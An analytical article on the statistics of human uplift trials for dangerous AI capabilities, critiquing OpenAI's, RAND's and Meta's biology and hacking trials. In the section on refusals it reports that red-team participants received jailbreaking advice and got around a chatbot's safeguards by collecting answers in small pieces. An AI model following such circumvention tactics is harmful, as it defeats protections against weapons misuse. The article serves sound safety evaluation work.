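# Statistical confounds in human uplift trials for dangerous AI capabilities

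## What a human uplift trial measures and what can distort it

A human uplift trial is an experiment that assigns people to work with or without an AI model and compares their results. Uplift is the change in results from having the model, measured against a stated alternative such as ordinary web search. Researchers have used the method to study programmers, lawyers and students. The trials that matter for AI safety concern dangerous abilities: biological work that could lead to a weapon, breaking into computer systems, and persuasion. These trials use harmless or simulated tasks in place of the dangerous ones, and students or professionals in place of attackers.

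An uplift trial has to allow for the possibility that the model makes no difference or makes people worse at the task, even though the word "uplift" suggests that it helps.

Developers run these trials because their safety policies depend on how much a model adds to what a person can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Testing the model alone cannot establish whether it meets that threshold. Governments have taken an interest for the same reason. Under the European Union's code of practice, providers must evaluate their models for each systemic risk they identify, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists human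 uplift studies among the ways to do so. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, from the research institute RAND, recommends that regulators require developers to report uplift.

For a while, developers could rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers and are easier to run than uplift trials. As long as models scored below human experts, a developer could argue that they had little to offer a would-be attacker. A high score, however, did not show that a model was dangerous. Models have since begun to outscore experts. In early 2025, according to an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a similar pattern across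 a growing number of fields. Anthropic (2026) said that its models pass most of the biology tests that are quick to run, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high.

Benchmarks don't measure what happens when a person tries to use the knowledge. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, from Active Site, which runs laboratory trials, compares a benchmark score to memorising a driver's manual. In *Long-Form Tasks*, written at the UK institute, Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink add that experts invent most benchmark questions, so nobody knows whether a real user would get stuck at the points they test. They call the human uplift study the "gold standard" for measuring helpfulness, but say it is slow and expensive. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial and found the results ambiguous, partly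 because more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

### How a trial runs

Researchers first choose whom to study, for example science students with no laboratory experience, and then recruit whoever they can get. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews about 16 studies with 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them. The samples ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and most came through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

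Participants take a baseline test of their skill at the task and report their past AI use before anyone knows who will get the AI. They do this first because people who know their group may answer differently or change how hard they try.

A computer then assigns each person to an arm at random. In stratified randomisation, it does this separately within groups of similar people, such as experienced and inexperienced programmers, so that the arms have similar proportions of each.

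Both arms receive the same task and the same amount of time, which can be hours or weeks. One arm has the AI model, and the other is usually an internet-only control, whose members may use search engines and websites but no AI. Some researchers give the control arm human experts or other software instead. For a more advanced biological threshold, Anthropic's policy suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The choice of comparison changes what the result means, because a model could offer a large uplift over web search but very little over its predecessors.

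Graders score the finished work without knowing which arm it came from, but participants cannot be blinded because they can tell whether they are using a chatbot. Their expectations can therefore distort the result. Control participants who feel disadvantaged may put in less effort, which inflates the apparent uplift, or work harder to prove themselves, which shrinks it.

Finally, the researchers compare the arms. The quantity they are trying to estimate, called the estimand, is defined by the people studied, the AI access they get, the comparison condition and the outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, suggests checking whether a claim fits into one sentence that names the population, the AI access, the outcome, the comparison, the period and the size of the effect with its uncertainty. If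 it doesn't, the claim probably goes further than the data.

### Reading a result: an invented example

Suppose that 200 novices attempt a task, 100 in each arm. Thirty succeed with AI and 20 succeed without it.

The uplift is 10 percentage points as a difference (30% minus 20%) and 1.5 as a risk ratio (30% divided by 20%). The two measures can leave very different impressions. A rise from 2% to 3% also gives a risk ratio of 1.5, but it means one extra success per hundred people instead of ten.

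Another 200 novices would have produced somewhat different numbers. A confidence interval shows that uncertainty as a range of effects compatible with the data. The standard error of the difference is √(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.20 × 0.80/100), or about 6.1 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +22 points. The interval for the risk ratio is roughly 0.9 to 2.5.

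A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this big, in either direction, if the AI made no difference. That probability, called the p-value, is about 0.10 here. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. (Anthropic uses "significantly help" to mean "help a great deal", not to refer to statistical significance.) *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI. This reduces false alarms, but with the same sample size it also makes a real uplift easier to miss, which may be the worse mistake in a safety test.

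Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. If the model raised success from 20% to 30%, this trial would reach significance only about 37% of the time. Reaching the usual 80% power would take nearly 300 people per arm. With 100 people per arm, the observed gap must be about 12 points to be significant, so if the true uplift is 10 points, every significant result in the AI's favour overstates it.

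Many trials are smaller than this one. According to the same guidelines, a trial with 30 people per arm has under 20% power to detect a moderate effect (0.4 standard deviations). That is correct for the guidelines' strict significance threshold. At the usual threshold of 0.05, power is about a third, which is still low.

Excluding participants who never used the model can make a nonsignificant result significant. Suppose 20 people in the AI arm never opened the model, and only two of them succeeded. If the analysis drops them because they did not receive the treatment, 28 of the remaining 80 succeeded, or 35%. The difference between the arms grows to 15 points, with an interval from about 2 to 28, and is now significant. But people who never open the tool may also put in less effort, and the control arm still includes people like them. Intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by counting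 everyone in the arm to which they were randomly assigned. It estimates the effect of being offered the model, which can be smaller than the effect of using it.

### Eight distortions, and only some of them confounders

Strictly, a confounder is a factor that affects the outcome and is also correlated with access to the AI, so its effect gets mixed up with the model's. People often use the word more loosely, for anything that spoils a trial.

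Unequal baseline skill is an obvious confound. A trial will overstate the model's usefulness if the people with AI were already better at the task than those without it, and understate it if they were worse. The problem is worst when people choose for themselves whether to use AI.

Two other confounds appear when researchers test the same people first without AI and then with it, because a change in score could come from the AI or from being tested a second time. The first is regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked for an extreme score to score closer to average the next time. People picked for low scores had, on average, some bad luck that will not repeat, so they improve even without AI and the uplift looks too large. Picking people for high scores makes the uplift look too small. The second is the practice effect, which is improvement from doing a task again, with or without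 AI. It also makes the uplift look too large.

Ceiling and floor effects both push the measured difference between arms towards zero. A ceiling effect occurs when people already score near full marks without help, so even a very useful model cannot raise their scores much. A floor effect occurs when the task is so hard that almost nobody succeeds in either arm. Floor effects also make the risk ratio unstable. With arms of equal size, two successes against one give a ratio of 2, which a single lucky participant could have produced.

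Contamination occurs when people assigned to work without AI use it anyway. It shrinks the measured difference between the groups, so a helpful model looks less helpful than it is. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that patients in a drug trial's control group probably cannot get the drug. People in an uplift trial's control group can easily open a chatbot in a browser.

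Learning and novelty effects are changes in the uplift itself. A learning effect is a change in uplift, usually an increase, as people get better at using the AI, so a short trial tends to understate what practised users could do. A practitioner at an AI company told the interviewers that a complete newcomer might show little uplift at first but succeed after six months with the tools. A novelty effect is a temporary change in behaviour or response because the AI is new to the person. If excitement makes people try harder for a week, a one-week trial overstates the lasting uplift. Neither effect is an error if the question is what people do on their first day with a model, but both become errors when someone uses the result to answer a different question.

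The table sets out what happens to each under two designs, assuming that the AI really does help.

| Distortion | Same people, first without AI and then with it | Two randomly assigned arms |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal baseline skill | Absent, since each person is their own comparison | Too high or too low by chance, less so in larger trials |
| Regression to the mean | Too high for selected low scorers, too low for high scorers | Cancels on average |
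| Practice effect | Too high | Cancels if both arms practise equally and have room to improve |
| Ceiling effect | Too close to zero | Too close to zero |
| Floor effect | Difference too close to zero, ratio unstable | Difference too close to zero, ratio unstable |
| Contamination | Too low, if people use AI in the first stage | Too low |
| Learning effect | Usually too low for practised users | Usually too low for practised users |
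| Novelty effect | Usually too high for lasting use | Usually too high for lasting use |

### What randomisation does and does not fix

Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in everything that was true of the participants beforehand, including things nobody thought to measure, which is why these trials are worth the expense. In any single trial, though, the arms can still differ by chance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that in Active Site's laboratory trial, 12 of the 77 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, against 3 of the 76 in the internet-only arm. A statistical test across all levels of education found no significant difference (p = 0.256). Such a test is little help in judging whether the gap matters, which depends on how strongly a degree predicts success at the bench. Researchers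 can reduce leftover imbalances by stratifying, or by adjusting the result for baseline scores.

Randomisation gives much less protection against what happens after assignment. For instance, if the weakest control participants drop out and are missing from the data, the remaining controls look stronger and the uplift looks smaller. The published guidelines use this case as an example of an inflated AI effect, which seems to be a mistake. Randomisation also can't fix a scale that is too short to capture the full range of performance, or stop control participants from using a chatbot.

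Methodologists sort these problems by the kind of conclusion they threaten. The usual scheme, from William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, has four types of validity:

- **Construct validity:** whether the tasks and scores capture the ability in question. A written plan may be a poor measure of whether someone could carry it out.
- **Internal validity:** whether access to the AI caused the difference between the arms.
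- **External validity:** whether the result carries over to other people, tasks, settings and models.
- **Statistical conclusion validity:** whether the data are strong enough to support what the researchers say about the existence and size of an effect.

Random assignment mainly helps with internal validity. It does not correct for choosing the wrong task. One practitioner in the interview study warned that finding no uplift on one route to a harmful outcome does not rule out uplift on routes nobody tested.

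The boundaries between these types are not always clear. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* classifies ceiling and floor effects as threats to internal validity, along with regression to the mean and contamination, although fixing them requires a better test, not better randomization. Paskov and colleagues omit the fourth type because their interviewees raised other kinds of difficulties, but it is the type most needed to show that a model is harmless.

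### Finding no difference and ruling one out

The invented trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to show that the model provides no uplift. The interval reaches up to 22 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a model that more than doubles the success rate, and also with one that slightly lowers it.

To rule out a meaningful uplift, researchers must set an equivalence margin before the trial, which is the largest uplift that would still count as too small to matter. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, and in a trial with 2,000 people per arm, 20.5% succeed with AI and 20% without it. The 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −2 to +3 points. This result is not significant either, but it excludes an uplift of more than 5 points.

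A statistically significant uplift can also be too small to matter. With 10,000 people per arm and success rates of 22% and 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. The uplift is significant because the interval excludes zero, but the whole interval is below the margin.

A confidence interval accounts only for chance. If half the control arm in the 2,000-person trial had secretly used a chatbot, the interval would be just as narrow, but the estimate would no longer describe the effect of having AI. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate. Ceiling effects, floor effects and too little time to learn the tool can also distort the estimate without widening the interval, and all of these problems tend to make a dangerous model look safer. To reassure people about a model, researchers therefore need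 a small estimate, a narrow interval and some evidence of assay sensitivity, meaning that the trial would have detected a real uplift if there had been one.

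## The first biology planning trials of 2024: OpenAI and RAND

In January 2024 OpenAI and RAND each published a trial of whether a chatbot helps people plan a biological attack. Both compared people who had a chatbot and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant uplift. The chatbots date from 2023, and larger trials of much stronger models have since superseded both results. In December 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), whose title states the opposite view.

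For most of 2024, though, these two trials made up much of the public evidence. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) listed four studies of chatbots and attack planning. Only OpenAI's and RAND's had an internet-only control group and clearly reported whether the result was statistically significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk, but the two trials were too small to support that conclusion.

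### OpenAI's GPT-4 study

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 "students" who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each cohort to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet, making four groups of 25.

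Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon. Each participant attempted all five in a single session of up to five hours, giving written answers and doing no laboratory work. The task order was random so that practice would not favour any one task. Control participants could be disqualified for using generative AI, and proctors watched the experts' screens, so contamination is unlikely, at least among the experts.

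An expert who did not know which arm the answers came from scored them from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether they contained the key steps) and completeness (whether they contained the details needed to carry out those steps). A second expert confirmed the scores. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it, because in practice the early failure would have stopped the work. Walsh (2024), who reviewed both trials for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score much like someone who got nothing right. If GPT-4 helped mainly with later steps, the scores might not reflect that help.

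Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and 0.82 points higher on completeness. For students the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI warned that the completeness gains might partly reflect longer answers, since chatbots write a lot and people searching the web don't note down everything they find. GPT-4 made no clear difference to the novelty of the answers, the time people took or how hard they found the tasks. On almost every task, more people with GPT-4 scored at least 8 for accuracy, OpenAI's threshold for increased concern, but these differences were not significant either.

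OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" and called the result inconclusive. Because the trial was inconclusive, "at most" claims too much. With 25 people per arm, a 95% confidence interval extends nearly 0.6 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the experts' average accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the interval for their gain would run from just above 0 to 1.7 points. A gain of 1.7 on a ten-point scale is not obviously mild. OpenAI also said that nobody yet knew how large a gain would be dangerous, so it had no equivalence margin to test against.

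### Correcting for many tests

Five measures, five tasks and two cohorts allow 50 comparisons between the arms. If GPT-4 had no effect and the tests were independent, testing each comparison at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would produce an average of 2.5 false positives. The chance of at least one would be 92%.

OpenAI guarded against this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.001, and the chance of even one false alarm stays at 5% or below. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect, and the table shows by how much for a trial with 25 people per arm. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for an improvement and need slightly less evidence than the usual two-sided tests. All effects are in standard deviations.

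| Test | Smallest observed gap that is significant | Smallest true effect detectable with 80% power | Power if the true effect is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, no correction | 0.57 | 0.8 | 41% |
| One-sided, no correction | 0.47 | 0.7 | 54% |
| One-sided, corrected for 10 tests | 0.76 | 1.0 | 19% |
| One-sided, corrected for 50 tests | 0.92 | 1.2 | 8% |

An effect of 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by convention, puts the average person in the AI arm ahead of about 79% of the control arm. After correction for 50 tests, that person would have had to be ahead of about 88% of the control arm for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the uplift. Having the same chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 standard deviations after the correction would have required 51 people per arm, about twice as many as took part. OpenAI limited the number of participants because of cost and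 time, and because every participant learns something about biological threats.

In a drug trial, the correction protects patients from useless drugs, since a company that tests twenty outcomes has a good chance of finding one that looks favourable by luck. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017), a set of slides on European guidance for drug trials, calls the correction "counterproductive" when tests are used to flag a possible risk. A trial of a dangerous capability is more like a check for side effects than a test of a drug's benefits. A false alarm leads to further testing and perhaps a delay, while a missed uplift could mean a developer releases a model that helps someone build a weapon. OpenAI also wrote that false negatives may be far worse than false positives in this kind of work, but it still applied the correction.

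### Was the correction too strict?

OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, without correction. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, focused a 2024 critique on this footnote. He argued that the correction is for researchers who search through many outcomes with no particular hypothesis. OpenAI, he said, had an obvious hypothesis, that a chatbot makes people more accurate, and needed only one test of it.

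He was largely right about this. A single test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and averaging each person's five accuracy scores removes some of the noise. Suppose GPT-4 raises the score on every task by 0.6 standard deviations, and one person's scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5. One uncorrected test of the average would detect the uplift about 85% of the time, while a test of any single task, corrected for 50 tests, would detect it about 14% of the time.

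However, OpenAI presented five measures side by side, so choosing total accuracy after seeing the results brings back some of the risk of a false positive. A reasonable compromise would have been to name total accuracy as the main outcome beforehand and correct for two tests, one per cohort. The smallest detectable effect would then have been about 0.8 standard deviations instead of 1.2. Marcus asked for a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test, meaning one chosen before the data are collected.

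Two of his other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, more experts reached the 8-point threshold with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to tossing five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. That comparison assumes the tasks are independent, but the same 50 people did all of them. If the AI arm happened to include a few stronger biologists, it would tend to lead on every task for that reason alone. With a correlation of 0.5 between tasks, the chance that the AI arm leads on all five if GPT-4 has no effect is about 1 in 6.

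Marcus also noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, compared with one of the 25 without it. The risk ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 33. The comparison was also picked from ten (five tasks in two cohorts) after the results were in, which is the situation the correction is meant to address.

### Why significant results from small trials exaggerate

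Even if OpenAI had run the single test that Marcus wanted and reported a significant result, readers would have had reason to doubt the size of the uplift.

With 25 people per arm and a one-sided test, a gap below 0.47 standard deviations cannot be significant. If the true uplift is 0.3 standard deviations, a trial can reach significance only by overestimating it by more than half. About 27% of trials would do so, and their estimates would average about 0.65, more than double the true uplift. After correcting for 50 tests, only about 2% of trials would reach significance, and their estimates would average about 1.0, more than three times the true uplift. With 500 people per arm, nearly every trial would reach significance, so the significant estimates would average close to 0.3.

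The exaggeration comes from selecting results for their statistical significance. OpenAI published its gains even though they were not significant, so this selection did not inflate its figure of 0.88. Readers would introduce the bias if they paid attention only to small trials with significant results. Larger trials would then tend to report smaller uplifts, even for the same model, and people could mistake the decline for an improvement in safeguards.

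### RAND's red-team exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play attackers. Forty-five people worked in 15 teams of three. The main comparison used 12 of these teams and four fictional scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second also had a chatbot called LLM A, and a third had the internet and a different chatbot, LLM B. Mouton and colleagues did not name the products, to avoid misconceptions about the risk from any one of them. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per member to write an attack plan, far longer than OpenAI's single session.

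Four biology specialists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). After the first round of scoring, they discussed their disagreements at a two-day meeting and scored again. Mouton and colleagues combined the biological and operational scores into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This penalises lopsided plans. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan with two scores of 3 gets 3.

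Plans averaged 3.52 for the internet-only teams and 3.30 for the teams with a chatbot, a difference of −0.22 that was not significant (p = 0.64). Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan counted as satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues concluded from this that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of chatbots available in summer 2023. Their published team scores give a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the difference. The average plan scored only 3.4, so a gain of 0.8 would be sizeable, and the trial could not rule it out.

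The interval is wide because each team wrote only one plan, so the trial compared eight plans written with a chatbot to four written without one. Peppin and colleagues gave RAND's sample size as 45 and described OpenAI's 100 participants as more than double that, but OpenAI's trial had about eight times as many independent results.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. An observed difference of that size would just about have been statistically significant, but if the true effect were 1.0 point, the trial would have had only about a 50% chance of producing a significant result. The true effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the trial to have 80% power. Mouton and colleagues also estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times the sample. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 33 times the sample,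 or roughly 400 teams.

With so few teams, each team's makeup mattered a great deal. RAND added three more teams to one scenario, all with a chatbot. Two had little experience of biology or chatbots, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third knew chatbots very well but had no biological or operational background, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. Three teams with LLM B and the same scenario therefore scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. The top score may be somewhat inflated, because only four specialists graded that plan and they skipped the discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging by its chat logs, the team also appeared to owe its score to careful reading of the academic literature and not to the chatbot. Mouton and colleagues concluded that team composition seemed to matter more than access to a chatbot.

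Four control teams are too few for random assignment to even out such differences reliably. One of the four spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario and got the lowest score in the control arm. Excluding that scenario changes the difference between the arms from −0.22 to −0.57.

According to Walsh, RAND's report and press release stated that chatbots add nothing to the risk that terrorists or other non-state groups will carry out a biological attack. He thought this might be an overstatement because the exercise covered only planning. The statistics also don't support a claim that strong. Mouton and colleagues wrote near the end of the report that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

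### Refusals and the choice of model

The RAND teams used chatbots with their safeguards in place. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. One team said it had "defaulted to using Google instead". LLM B refused less often, but its users lost time getting round its safeguards, collecting answers in small pieces and checking them for errors. The teams had a short written introduction to chatbots, which included advice on jailbreaking (wording requests so that a model answers what it would normally refuse), but several still struggled, so RAND added the team of chatbot experts.

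Refusals weaken the treatment in a trial, much as contamination weakens the control. Suppose a chatbot would improve a plan by 1 point if it answered everything, but refusals cut the benefit to half a point. The trial would then need four times as many teams to detect the benefit.

Whether leaving the safeguards on is a flaw depends on what the trial is meant to estimate. They should stay on if the aim is to estimate what a public chatbot adds for ordinary users, who would meet them too. Estimating what the underlying model could add if the safeguards failed requires a version that does not refuse. The RAND exercise measured what chatbots added with safeguards on, but its conclusion about their "capability frontier" reads like a claim about the underlying models. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that they had not examined models without safeguards.

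OpenAI dealt with refusals by giving its experts a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version. A text search found signs of refusal in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get past the safeguards.

This decision meant that the experts differed from the students in both skill and the model they used. Either difference could explain the experts' larger gain, and so could chance. If scores in both cohorts had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the two accuracy gains, 0.63 points, would have a standard error of 0.6. Marcus nevertheless took the results to mean that GPT-4 helps experts and that non-experts are less of a worry. To separate the effects of skill and safeguards, OpenAI would have had to randomly assign the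 two versions within each cohort.

OpenAI suggested that the research-only model might help explain why its conclusion differed from RAND's. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in their tasks, scoring, sample size, time limits and whether they studied individuals or teams. Even with refusals removed, OpenAI's trial did not show everything GPT-4 could do, because participants had no web browsing or data analysis tools in the model and some people in the AI arm never sent it a message.

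## Meta's two-stage hacking trial: regression to the mean and practice

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3 405B, a language model that anyone could download, and published a trial of whether it helped people break into computers. Meta tested the same people twice, first without the model and then with it, whereas OpenAI and RAND had compared separate groups. The trial found no statistically significant uplift. Novices did somewhat better in the second test and experts did slightly worse. The model or the order of the tests could have caused that pattern.

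The model is long out of date. The design remains tempting, because testing each person twice takes far fewer participants than comparing separate groups.

### Two hours, one of them with AI

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the model, describes the trial in a paragraph. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a longer study of the model's cybersecurity risks, gives the details. Of 141 Meta employees who volunteered, 62 completed both stages. Wan and colleagues sorted them into 31 experts and 31 novices based on self-reported experience. Experts had worked professionally in offensive security, played in realistic hacking competitions or held practical hacking certificates. Everyone else counted as a novice, though all could use a Linux terminal.

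Each participant spent an hour trying to take control of a practice machine on Hack The Box, a hacking simulation service, using search engines but no AI. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour on a different machine, this time with both search engines and Llama 3 405B. The chatbot was unmoderated, so refusals should have been less of a problem than in RAND's exercise. It wasn't connected to the hacking tools, so participants had to copy text back and forth. Nobody told them how much to use it.

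An attack had four phases: scouting the target, finding a weakness, getting in and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and the study lead corrected their reports using records of the commands they typed.

| Second hour compared with the first | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed | 22% more (39 against 32) | 6% fewer |
| Average time per phase | 9 min 12 s shorter | 1 min 44 s shorter |
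| p-value | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The times cover only people who reached the same phase in both hours. They therefore leave out the kind of uplift that matters most, when someone gets through a phase only with the model's help. No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* concludes that both groups showed "insignificant uplift". "Insignificant" could mean too small to matter or not statistically significant, and the trial supports only the second reading. Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in their main text, but write in their appendix that "sound conclusions cannot be drawn" about whether the model, chance or bias produced the differences.

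The appendix is right. Treating the p-value of 0.34 as a test of the novices' 22% gain gives a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 19% fewer phases to 83% more. Wan and colleagues used a log-rank test, which compares how quickly people finish. In its standard form, this test treats the two hours as the work of different people, so it loses the main advantage of testing everyone twice. A test based on each person's own change might have given a narrower interval.

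### What else changed between the two hours

The order of the trial's stages is a larger problem than the wide interval. Everyone used the AI only in the second hour, so the change between the hours combines the model's effect with the effect of going second, and even a narrow interval would not separate the two.

Practice probably helped in the second hour, even though the machine was different. Scouting a target is much the same on any machine, and after an hour with unfamiliar tools, people know them better. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* reports that people improve on a second cognitive test even when it is a different version of equal difficulty. *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* reports that the gain is usually largest between the first and second attempts and levels off after three or four. Hacking is not a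 cognitive test, but Meta's two hours were the first and second attempts for novices with no experience of this kind of task.

A small practice effect would be enough to explain the result. The novices completed seven more phases in the second hour. If seven of the 31 got one phase further because of what they had learned in the first hour, that would account for the whole increase without any help from the model.

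Other factors biased the results against the AI. Participants were more tired in the second hour, and some early sessions overran, which may have rushed people who had meetings afterwards. One participant did not interrupt the chatbot's long answers, so that the researchers would have the full text. An outage also forced seven of the experts to do their second hour on a later day, when they were neither warmed up nor tired from the first.

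Nobody knows how large these effects were or whether they raised or lowered the total. The model raised the novices' total by about 2% if going second raised it by 20%, and by about 52% if going second lowered it by 20%.

The participants' own impressions don't establish whether the model made them faster. Twenty-two of the 31 novices and 17 of the 31 experts thought they had learned faster with it. But people who sped up more in the second hour were only slightly more likely to rate the model as helpful, with correlations below 0.2.

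Meta controlled for one confound, the difficulty of the machines. Within each group, it randomly assigned half the participants to attack one machine first and half to attack the other first. If one machine was easier, half the group had an advantage in the second hour and the other half had a disadvantage, and the two cancelled out. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* doesn't mention this randomization, so a reader of that paper alone might suspect that the second machine was easier.

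### Separating the AI from the order

Meta could have randomised the order of AI access in the same way. In a crossover trial, half the participants work without AI and then with it, and the other half do the reverse. Let *u* be the uplift and *p* the effect of going second, which applies to both halves. From the first hour to the second, the results of people who get the AI second change by *p* + *u*, and the results of people who get it first change by *p* − *u*. Half the difference between these changes is *u*, and their average is *p*.

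Meta's novices completed an average of 0.23 more phases in their second hour. Suppose another group had started with the AI and completed 0.03 fewer phases in their second hour, without it. The uplift would be half of 0.23 + 0.03, or 0.13 phases, and the effect of it being the second hour would be 0.10. Randomising the order of the machines as well gives four sequences, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the AI, the order and the difficulty of the task.

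Crossover trials are common in medicine, where their weakness is carryover, an effect of the first treatment that lasts into the second period. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* explains that carryover usually affects only one sequence. A drug taken first can make the placebo that follows look effective, but a placebo has no effect to carry over. Doctors leave a gap between the treatments so that the drug can wear off.

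People remember what a chatbot taught them an hour ago, so those who had the AI first may keep some of its benefit when they lose it. If they do, the crossover understates the uplift by half of what they keep. In the example, keeping 0.10 phases' worth would reduce the estimate from 0.13 to 0.08. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* points out that the design also assumes the treatment works equally well in either period. This assumption may fail too, since someone who has already struggled without a chatbot may ask it better questions.

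If researchers expect a lot of carryover, they can plan to analyse only the first hour, in which the two halves form an ordinary two-arm trial. Researchers can also have a separate, randomly chosen group work twice without AI. This group's improvement measures the effect of going second, and subtracting it from the other group's improvement leaves the uplift. Researchers who evaluate training programmes often include such a group.

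These remedies require very different numbers of people. The table shows how many each design needs to match the precision of a crossover with 62 people, assuming a correlation of 0.6 between a person's scores in the two hours.

| Design | What it estimates | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone without AI, then with it (Meta) | Uplift plus the effect of going second | 62 |
| Crossover | Uplift minus half of any carryover | 62 |
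| Half get AI in the second hour, half work twice without it | Uplift | 248 |
| Two separate arms, one task each | Uplift | 310 |

Meta could have run a crossover with the same 62 volunteers without losing precision, as long as its analysis still used each person's own change. Later hacking trials have mostly used separate arms. For example, *Beyond Automation* (2026) matched 40 people in pairs and gave an AI model to one person in each pair at random, so nobody worked twice.

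### How regression to the mean arises

When researchers test people twice and group them by their first score, low scorers tend to do better the second time and high scorers worse. Morton and Torgerson (2005), in *Regression to the mean*, warn that this can be mistaken for a treatment effect.

The reason is that a score is partly skill and partly luck. Suppose skill stays the same between two tests, luck on one is unrelated to luck on the other, and both have the same mean and spread. The correlation between the scores then equals the share of the variation that comes from skill. With a correlation of 0.6, someone who scores 20 points above the mean owes, on average, 12 of those points to skill and 8 to luck. The skill carries over to the next test, but the luck averages out to zero. This gives:

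expected second score = mean + correlation × (first score − mean)

Several published methods for correcting regression to the mean use this formula or a close variant, according to the review *Statistical methods for analyzing change over time of continuous outcomes*.

If scores on a test follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, the bottom third of people average 33.64, or 1.09 standard deviations below the mean. The formula gives them an expected average of 50 + 0.6 × (33.64 − 50) = 40.18 on the second test.

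| Group, by first score | First test | Second test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | 33.64 | 40.18 | +6.54 |
| Middle third | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Top third | 66.36 | 59.82 | −6.54 |

Nobody in this example received any treatment. If a researcher called the bottom third novices and the top third experts, and gave everyone a useless chatbot before the second test, the chatbot would appear to raise novices' scores by 6.5 points and lower experts' scores by the same amount. The researcher could plausibly explain this by saying that the chatbot supplies knowledge that novices lack and distracts experts who already have it.

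A noisier test produces a larger artefact. The bottom third would gain 1.6 points if the correlation between the tests were 0.9, and 11.5 points if it were 0.3. The number of phases someone completes in one hour on one machine is probably a noisy measure, because a single early guess can decide whether they get any further.

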